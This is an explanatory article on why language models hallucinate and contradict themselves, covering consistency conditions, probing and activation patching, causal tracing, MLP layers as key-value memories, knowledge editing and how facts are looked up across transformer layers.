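# How the storage and retrieval of knowledge in language models leads to factual errors and logical inconsistency

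## Factual errors, inconsistency and the parts of a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Engineers train it on a very large collection of documents, from which it learns many facts. It stores these in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Researchers call the facts that a model can produce from its weights alone, without documents or a search engine, its parametric knowledge. Language models also state falsehoods fluently and give contradictory answers. One explanation for many of these errors is how the weights store facts and how the model retrieves them while it writes.

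Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, illustrate the problem with a small fact: Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. It has a subject (Oasis), a relation (first played at) and an object (the Boardwalk). A model can fail with it in several ways. Asked where Oasis first played, it may invent a venue. It may name the Boardwalk correctly and then name the wrong band when the question is which famous band played its first gig there. When a model has trained only on "A is B" and cannot answer "B is A", researchers speak of the reversal curse. Or it may handle both questions and still stumble on a longer one, such as "In which city is the club where Oasis played their first gig?" That is a two-hop question: the answer requires chaining two facts through a club that the question does not name. (Even a right answer there proves little. Oasis come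 from Manchester, so a model with no record of the venue could guess the city.)

These wrong answers look alike but may have different causes. The model may never have stored the fact in its weights, or it may have encoded the fact but fail to recall it when someone asks. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context resembling its training text. Failure to recall encoded facts is common. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models had encoded nearly all the facts in their test but still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly.

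### Hallucination and logical consistency

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for claims that the source document does not support, including true ones. As models grew more capable, it came to cover claims that are wrong about the world.

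The same output can be a hallucination in the older sense of the word but not in the newer one, or the reverse. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify its reference world and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. For parametric knowledge, the standard is the real world, and the model has no document to consult. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature hallucinates, because Jon Fosse won it.

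A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the information, and abstaining does not count as hallucination. Models often fail to abstain even when asked to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

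Those three dates are also inconsistent, because a person has only one date of birth. A model is logically consistent if its answers could all be true together and it accepts what they directly imply. A consistent model can still be wrong. For example, it could say that Oasis played their first gig in an invented club, and all its other answers could agree with that. When answers contradict each other, at least one must be false, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

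Three elementary conditions cover most of what researchers test. Write P(A) for the probability that a model assigns to the truth of statement A. For a statement and its negation,

P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

For a relation R and its inverse R⁻¹,

P(a R b) = P(b R⁻¹ a).

"Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" and "the Boardwalk hosted the first Oasis gig" are one claim in two wordings, so they should receive one probability. The third condition concerns implication: a model that accepts A and accepts "A implies B" should accept B. In probabilities,

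P(B) ≥ P(A) + P(A implies B) − 1,

so a model that gives 0.9 to each premise owes the conclusion at least 0.8.

The inverse condition applies only to a model's judgements about whether a claim is true. Suppose a model names the Boardwalk when asked where Oasis played their first gig, but names another band when asked who made their debut at the Boardwalk. It has not strictly contradicted itself, because two bands could have made their debuts in the same club. It would contradict itself if it denied that the Boardwalk hosted the first Oasis gig. Many apparent failures of logic are similarly failures of recall.

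Language models do sometimes contradict themselves outright. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from older models. Llama-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. Macaw, a question-answering model, answered yes when asked whether a magpie is a bird and whether birds have wings, but no when asked whether a magpie has wings.

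Newer models can still fall far short of the negation condition. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, 160 short texts and asked of each whether a certain label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.29 on average when the researchers took them from the model's first output token, and by 0.12 when the model wrote them out. By the first measure, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The size of the violation depends heavily on how the probabilities are extracted. It also depends on the model: the paper cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 met the condition almost perfectly. Meeting the condition does not show that a model is accurate. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), a study of simulated opinions, distinguishes the condition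 from calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true, and distinguishes both from full probabilistic coherence.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

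A large model stacks dozens of layers, and each has two parts. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. At the end of "Oasis played their first gig at", for instance, a head can bring forward information that has accumulated at the position of "Oasis". The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position on its own. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, suppresses some of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Many researchers think that much factual association sits in these MLP matrices. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does the following to the vector h at a position:

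h ← h + attention(h, earlier positions)

h ← h + MLP(h)

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The numbers computed during a run, called activations, change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed. Because each part of the model adds its output to a shared vector, researchers can examine what a single part contributed and alter it while leaving the rest of the run alone.

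Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

The pretraining objective contains no term for consistency. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by writing the objective as a logical formula, a long conjunction with one condition for each token in the text. Training on "When driving, it is not safe to drink alcohol" raises the probability of "alcohol" at the end of that sentence, but does not directly lower it after "When driving, it is safe to drink". Any consistency a pretrained model has must therefore come from regularities in the text.

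Richardson and colleagues then tested twelve open pretrained models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on simple statements such as "A Golden Retriever is a dog". The models did better than chance on the negation condition in only 16 to 23% of examples. Larger models did not reliably score higher. On implication, the score fell from 80% for the smallest Gemma-3 model to 45% for the largest one tested, because the larger models tended to put more probability on the specific word ("dog") than on the general one that follows from it ("mammal"). This may reflect how people write more than what those models would answer if asked, since a next-token probability measures how text is likely to continue. The researchers rescaled the probabilities to allow for this, but they still warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

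### What each kind of evidence can prove

The simplest evidence comes from behavioural tests, in which researchers ask a model questions and grade its answers. These tests don't require access to the model's internals, so they work on commercial systems whose owners keep the weights private. Careful design can make them more informative. Calderon and colleagues, for example, show a model the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the object of a fact appears, and check whether it can supply the object. They count the fact as known only if the model also answers four separate questions about it, two in each direction. A model that passes the first test but fails the second holds the fact in some form. However, behavioural tests cannot show where the fact is stored or which internal step failed, and they cannot distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge.

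A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. The usual kind is linear. It computes w·h + b, where h is an activation vector and researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, and it classifies the property as present if the result is positive. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones, the activations carry information that a weighted sum can extract. However, a probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard safeguard, a control task with random labels. A probe that learns the random labels just as easily as the real ones reveals little about the model.

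A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 model, while instructing the model to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions. They split the activations at one layer into thousands of component features and ranked these twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Deleting these shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Even the shared features did not control honesty, since almost all the flips were from "True" to "False", regardless of which answer was correct.

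That result comes from one model and one layer, but *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar gap between what a probe can read and what influences the answer in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the positions of the objects, yet those positions no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, the probe had difficulty reading the count from positions that did influence the answer. So a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent or unused.

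Researchers have to intervene in a model to test what causes its answers. One method, activation patching, replaces an activation with one from another run. For example, they might run a model on a prompt about Oasis, run it again with a different band's name, copy a single activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the model answers "Boardwalk" again. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying can affect the result. Copying from the first run into the second tests whether the activation is enough to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. In a toy circuit that responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace", the first test identifies a single neuron, while the second also identifies the components that provide its input.

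*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often find a set of components that is enough to change a behaviour and call it *the* mechanism, when other routes through the network might have the same effect. Redundancy also makes it harder to test whether a component is necessary, since a backup route can preserve the answer after a patch has disabled the usual one. The best evidence therefore combines several results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for showing that patching restores the behaviour, that removing the component destroys it, and that the effect carries over to new examples.

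Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour: h ← h + αv, where α sets the strength. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that v often comes from a probe. If steering along a "truth" direction makes answers more accurate, that direction has some causal effect on the output. The model may still not rely on it without steering, and strong steering can disturb much else. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lists effectiveness, faithfulness and selectivity as the open questions about such interventions.

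### The storage hypothesis and its boundary

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) attributes conflicts between a model's output and world knowledge to several factors, including how the model "captures, stores, and expresses factual knowledge". A more specific claim is that many false statements and contradictions result from how the weights store facts and how the model retrieves them.

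This version of the hypothesis makes testable predictions. Errors should cluster on facts that appear in the training text rarely, or in only one direction. A different cue should often retrieve a fact that a plain question missed, and intervening where the model stores or looks up the fact should change the answer. If models made errors just as often when the relevant facts were in the prompt, storage would not explain those errors. The hypothesis would also be weakened if most false statements disappeared once developers stopped rewarding guesses, with the stored facts unchanged.

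That last possibility comes from the main rival explanation. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The argument does not depend on the transformer's design or on next-word prediction. The two explanations are compatible for facts that a model never stored. The gap in storage explains why the model has no right answer to give, and the grading explains why it gives a wrong one anyway. They differ over encoded facts, because a reward for guessing does not explain why a model can name the venue but not the band.

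Some errors don't involve stored facts. The contradictions that Li and colleagues measured are an example, because the texts were in the prompt. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys other such errors, including cases where earlier information in a prompt disrupts the retrieval of later updates.

In the clearest example, from *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) asked a model how many r's there are in "strawberry" and had it go through the letters with a running count. The model counted correctly throughout, and when its written working was short, its final answer was correct too. With longer working, it answered 6, and then 8, because it gave some other tally, such as the total over everything it had written. Karim and colleagues call this a procedural hallucination.

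In a separate task, the researchers examined the model's activations. Each prompt assigned a value to one key and, after some filler text, a different value to another key, then asked for the first key's value. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, often answered incorrectly. With 256 tokens of filler, a probe on the final layer recovered the right value in 74% of those errors, against about 2% by chance, so in those cases the activations contained the right value even though the output was wrong. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model answered none of 400 trials correctly, but it answered 399 correctly when the researchers restated the correct pairing every 128 tokens. The prompts were artificial and the models in the main experiments were small, so these results do not show how often larger models make such errors in ordinary use.

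## How facts are stored in the weights

About two-thirds of a transformer's weights are in its MLP layers, and much of the research on where models store facts has focused on them. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) is the usual starting point ("feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer). A key-value memory is a list of pairs, each with a key and a value. Reading from it means comparing an input with every key and taking a blend of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the input.

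### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

MLP(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

Here x is the vector that the layer reads at one token position, a list of d numbers. K and V are the layer's two weight matrices, and each has one row of d numbers for every pair in the memory. Row i of K is a key, kᵢ, and row i of V is the value that belongs to it, vᵢ. Multiplying x by Kᵀ (K with its rows turned into columns) gives one dot product per key, which is large when x points in much the same direction as that key. The function f then acts on each dot product separately. In older models it is usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Written out pair by pair, the formula becomes

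MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Each pair is one neuron. The key determines when the neuron fires, mᵢ is its activation, and the value is the vector it adds to the residual stream, scaled by mᵢ.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the keys respond to patterns a person would recognise. They sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they found the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often topics, such as television shows.

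The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each one into a ranking of possible next words and compared its top word with the word that had followed the key's best-matching passage. In the first ten layers, the two words almost never matched. In later layers, they matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

This experiment shows that keys in MLP layers match general kinds of text. It is often cited as evidence that the layers store facts, but a key that matches text about television does not record when a particular show was first broadcast. Single neurons also had little influence on the output. A typical passage activated between 10 and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word did not match the top word of any of its values. If such a layer stores a fact, it probably stores it in a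 combination of neurons.

### A memory small enough to work by hand

A toy version shows how blending can produce errors. Leave out f and use a single matrix W that turns keys directly into values. To store two pairs, add up their outer products (the grid of numbers made by multiplying every entry of v by every entry of k):

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

To read the memory, multiply W by a query q:

Wq = (k₁ · q)v₁ + (k₂ · q)v₂

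Let k₁ = (1, 0) represent Oasis and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) another band, and let v₁ and v₂ represent the clubs where they debuted. Both keys have length 1, and they overlap because the bands are similar. Their dot product is 0.6, so reading k₁ returns v₁ + 0.6v₂. The second term is interference from the other band's club in the answer about Oasis.

A little interference doesn't change the answer, since v₁ is still the larger part of the result. But interference from several bands can add up. Suppose the memory also holds a third band with the key (0.6, −0.8), which debuted in the same club as the second. Reading k₁ now returns v₁ + 1.2v₂, so the wrong club has the larger weight, even though the right one was stored.

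If the memory again holds only two pairs and is queried with the key (0.8, 0.6), for a band it never stored, it returns 0.8v₁ + 0.96v₂. If v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, this output has length 1.25, slightly more than the 1.17 for the stored Oasis key, so a strong output doesn't show that the band was stored. The gap between the two clubs' coefficients is narrower (0.16 against 0.4), which a later layer could in principle use as a sign of doubt. The memory returns nothing only if the query is perpendicular to every key, and in two dimensions no query is perpendicular to both of these.

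Real models have many more dimensions. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a memory of this kind that returns the right output because its keys are nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.016. But a model's vectors for similar subjects aren't random, so the vectors for two Manchester bands presumably overlap more than those for a band and a chemical element.

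There are also better ways to write to the memory than adding up pairs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a linear memory fitted by least squares, so W minimizes the total squared error over all the stored pairs. With two keys in two dimensions, the fit is exact and the interference disappears. The key that was never stored still produces an output, now 0.35v₁ + 0.75v₂.

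A threshold also helps. Real MLP layers can have one because they add a constant to each dot product before applying f. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes this constant in its fuller formula. Subtracting 0.7 from each match and setting negative results to zero gives the last column below.

| Query | Sum of pairs | Least-squares fit | Threshold of 0.7 |
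|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), stored | v₁ + 0.6v₂ | v₁ | 0.3v₁ |
| (0.6, 0.8), stored | 0.6v₁ + v₂ | v₂ | 0.3v₂ |
| (0.8, 0.6), never stored | 0.8v₁ + 0.96v₂ | 0.35v₁ + 0.75v₂ | 0.1v₁ + 0.26v₂ |

The threshold removes the interference between stored keys, but the memory still returns an answer for the unknown band that is almost as strong as the answer for a known one. Raising the threshold to 0.97 would remove that answer, but the memory would then also return nothing for Oasis if a different sentence produced a slightly different vector for the name. In this toy example, at least, the memory can retrieve a fact from new wording because it responds to vectors that overlap with a stored key without matching it exactly, which is also why it returns answers for names it hasn't stored.

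Training a language model produces weights with a form similar to W. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as a key-value system over its training examples. Each training step adds an outer product of an error signal and the layer's input to the weights. The weights therefore accumulate a long series of corrections, and a fact that appears in many documents contributes many of them.

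Real MLP layers differ from the toy model in other ways. In many newer models, each neuron's activation is the product of two matches, one of which acts as a gate. This activation can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its vector instead of adding it. The input for "Oasis" also varies with context, because earlier layers build it from the name and the surrounding text. Finally, a model has dozens of these layers in sequence. Each adds its output to a vector that later layers take as input, so a later layer can strengthen or cancel what an earlier one added.

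Geva and Meng also define a key differently. Geva and colleagues treat each neuron as having its own key and value, whereas Meng and colleagues treat the whole pattern of activation across a layer's neurons as the key. In Meng's account, a single fact can therefore involve thousands of neurons, and a single neuron can contribute to many facts.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues also tried to find out which layers a model uses when it recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The procedure has three runs:

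1. Run the model normally and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and one token position put back the saved activation from the normal run. Let the model finish and see how much of the probability returns.

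They repeated the third run for each layer and position in turn. The measure is the indirect effect:

P("Seattle" with noise and one activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

The model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is very small by present standards. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, also had large effects, which was expected because the model's answer is computed from them. The effect in the middle layers, long before the answer is produced, was a new finding.

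The researchers then restored the contributions of the MLP layers and of attention separately. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. In a further test, they restored an activation in a low layer but fixed the outputs of the later MLP layers at that position to their values from the noisy run. The restored activation then lost its effect. Fixing the attention outputs instead made no comparable difference, so the information apparently had to pass through the MLP layers to become useful.

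From this, they proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve a subject's properties as the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later carries those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any given fact. To test this, they calculated a small change to the second matrix of one MLP layer that should link a subject to a new object. The model then produced the new fact, including when the prompt was paraphrased.

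The tracing evidence shows which activations are enough to restore part of an answer, but not that the model needs them, so it does not establish that "facts are stored in layer 15". The best single activation restored less than half of what the noise had removed. Averages over 1,000 facts may also hide large differences between facts. Tracing is also less precise than its description suggests, because researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once.

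### The dispute over location

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, that should also be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They chose 652 facts that the model completed correctly, traced each one, and then edited each at a range of layers with the method of Meng and colleagues. They measured an edit's success by how far it raised the probability of the new, false object, as a share of the largest rise possible:

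(P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

The strength of a fact's traced effect at a layer was almost unrelated to how well editing the fact at that layer worked. At layer 6, which this method usually edits in GPT-J, facts with a stronger traced effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editors normally change, but edits to those facts still worked.

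The edits scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which may have left little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other measures of success, including whether the edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it spared similar subjects. They also tried tasks in which location should matter more, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one. Tracing never explained more than about an additional 3% of the variation. It did best when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task close to the tracing procedure. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

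Hase and colleagues' suggested explanation is that an edit can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They found this puzzling because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones. The two groups read earlier work on this dependence in opposite ways. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect on the model, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

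Causal tracing still shows where information about the answer is present while the model runs, and editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the output, but neither result can be inferred from the other. A successful edit at layer 6 does not prove that the old fact was stored there. In the discussion of a later study, Neel Nanda described such edits as inserting "louder facts" that drown out the old ones. Hase and colleagues used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters, so their numbers may not carry over to current systems, but inferring one result from the other would be invalid in a model of any size.

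The later study, *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), looked for storage at a finer scale. The team at Google DeepMind asked Pythia 2.8B, another small open model, which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes played. They traced the lookup to MLP layers 2 to 6, at the last token of the athlete's name. After these layers, they could easily extract the sport from the residual stream with a weighted sum. But they could not assign the lookup to particular neurons, or even to one layer. They ruled out the simplest hypothesis, in which single neurons recognise a combination of name tokens and directly output everything the model knows about the person. Cutting the connections between the five layers broke the lookup, so the layers were not duplicating one another's work.

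Nanda and his colleagues concluded that there may be little to understand about how the lookup works internally. If a network has memorised that one name goes with basketball and another with baseball, no general rule connects them, and the intermediate steps need not correspond to any concept. They recommended studying the output of these layers and treating their internals as a lookup table.

### Many neurons, but related concepts

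By 2023 most interpretability researchers had given up on understanding models through single neurons, because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A popular explanation was superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. The overlapping keys in the toy memory are a simple case of superposition. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead of the neurons.

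*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reopened the question. It found that earlier comparisons had often used the output of the MLP layer, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together, instead of the activations of the neurons themselves. Using the activations made the set of components needed to explain a behaviour about 100 times smaller. Around 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to account almost fully for how the model matched verbs to singular or plural subjects. In a version of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the researchers also found small groups of neurons for factual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing these neurons' activations changed the answer.

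The most direct evidence on how facts are stored comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026). Earlier descriptions of neurons were mostly based on what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their output to another layer. They describe facts as distributed but still readable, because it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

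One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it asks about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs, computer security and the Bible, seem unrelated, and an automatically written description of when it fires does not mention the name. Its output is the same in both cases, however. It stores neither fact by itself, but supplies the name that is part of both. Cases in which a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once made up about 1% or less of their sample.

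This conflicts with the athlete study less than it might seem to, because the "John" neuron works close to the output, where the model chooses a word, while Nanda and his colleagues studied the early layers that turn a name into a set of properties. Perhaps the early lookup is as opaque as they thought and the neurons that use its results are readable.

Researchers still disagree about how far this readability extends. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. He proposed, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons that had discouraged the field. Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of his at the company Goodfire (2026) followed with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied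 Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts used for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. As models grew, the share of neurons needed for each token fell, from 38% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These neurons are needed to predict text in general, and any one fact presumably depends on far fewer. Still, a handful of faulty neurons is unlikely to explain a large model's wrong answer.

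Suppose a model names the wrong club for the first Oasis gig, and a researcher wants to know whether the error comes from storage. The neurons that add "Boardwalk" may have fired while others added a different club more strongly, as in the toy memory that returned v₁ + 1.2v₂. Or no neurons may have added "Boardwalk". If neurons can be interpreted from their outputs, the researcher can distinguish these cases by listing what each neuron contributed. In the second case, the model may lack the fact, or the question may have produced a vector that did not match the right keys. To tell which, the researcher has to try other cues, such as the original Wikipedia sentence.

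Neurons for related concepts, such as Manchester, live music or the 1990s, could help a model recall the Boardwalk. But they would probably also fire for the same question in a model that had never stored the venue, where they would favour some other plausible Manchester club. A researcher who found them active would therefore know what the model associates with Oasis, but not whether it has stored this fact.

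Switching neurons off can give misleading results when storage is distributed. Backup routes can hide what a single neuron contributes. If the answer disappears when a hundred neurons are switched off, those neurons may have served many facts at once. For instance, suppressing the "John" neuron could weaken the Gospel answer without removing anything specific to the Gospel. A convincing test therefore has to show that the model loses the tested fact but still recalls others with the same subject, relation or object.

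## How a stored fact is looked up

Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", a model should continue with "Apple". Attention heads copy only from earlier positions, so nothing the model computes at the word "Music" can depend on the words "is owned by". If it retrieves facts about the company at that point, it does so before the relation (ownership) is available, and a later step has to pick out the owner from those facts.

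### From subject to answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) describe this process in three steps:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token ("Music") with many attributes of the subject.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the final position ("by").
3. In later layers, attention heads at the final position read the enriched subject vector and extract the attribute that fits the relation ("Apple").

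They studied a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

The researchers used the logit lens to see what the subject vector contained. This method applies the model's final conversion to an intermediate vector, which gives a ranking of possible next tokens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They took the top 50 tokens for each subject and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to almost 50%, far higher than at other positions in the prompt. The researchers then set either the MLP or the attention outputs at the subject's last token to zero for ten consecutive layers. In GPT-2, removing the early MLP outputs reduced the share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced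 it by less than 30%.

A second experiment, attention knockout, tested when information reaches the final position. An attention head gives each earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the final position receives no information from that position. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, but the effect peaked in earlier layers, which suggests that information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

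They also applied the logit lens to what each attention layer added at the final position. In GPT-2, the top token matched the model's eventual answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Blocking the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%. Extraction involves selection, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject vector that the attention layer read.

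Some attention heads appear to store facts, as MLP layers do. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, a head's weights linked one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer. For nearly a third of the GPT-2 prompts, no attention layer ranked the answer first, so the three steps don't describe every correct recall.

### Relations as linear maps

Many nonlinear operations separate the subject vector from the answer, but for some relations a single matrix gives nearly the same result. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximate the computation as

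o = W_r s + b_r

Here s is the vector at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and o is the final-layer vector from which the model produces the first token of the object. The matrix W_r and the vector b_r are specific to the relation r and should work for every subject. For the relation "plays the instrument", the map should give "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens.

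The researchers derived W_r from the model without training. For eight examples of a relation, they calculated how a small change in each number in s would change each number in o, and averaged the results. They then scaled W_r up by a constant, because the unscaled matrix underestimated the changes.

They tested 47 relations in GPT-J. For almost half of them, the map's top token matched the model's for more than 60% of new subjects. But for the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. The worst results were mostly for relations whose objects are people or companies, so a linear map may also work poorly for "is owned by".

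Hernandez and colleagues also ran the maps backwards to change the model's answers. They used W_r to calculate what to add to the Miles Davis vector to make the model answer "guitar". In the relations they plotted in detail, such changes worked about as well as replacing the whole vector with a guitarist's, which is good evidence that the model uses the information the map extracts.

The same maps can recover a true answer when the model outputs a false one. In each of 11,891 prompts, the researchers stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo," and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J ranked the true object first in 2% of cases. Applying the map to the last mention of the subject ranked it first in 54%, and among the top three in 71%. However, repeating a falsehood makes the model likely to copy it, so these results don't show how often the true answer can be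 recovered when the model makes an ordinary error.

### Adding up weak contributions

The model gives each token a score, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Because the residual stream is a sum, each score is approximately a sum too, and researchers can calculate how much each attention head and MLP layer contributed to it.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, did this mainly for Pythia-2.8B, using a small set of handwritten prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four kinds of contribution:

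- Subject heads read the subject and raise the scores of its attributes, whatever the relation. They raise "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.
- Relation heads read the relation and raise many possible objects, such as Italy and Spain, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads read both.
- MLP layers at the final position raise many objects of the right type without favouring the correct one.

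Italy gets the highest score because all four raise it. Many of these components couldn't produce the right answer alone, but their sum is much more reliable. This process is looser than the one Geva and colleagues describe, in which the final position uses the relation to query the subject. Much of the support for an answer comes from components that respond to only the subject or only the relation.

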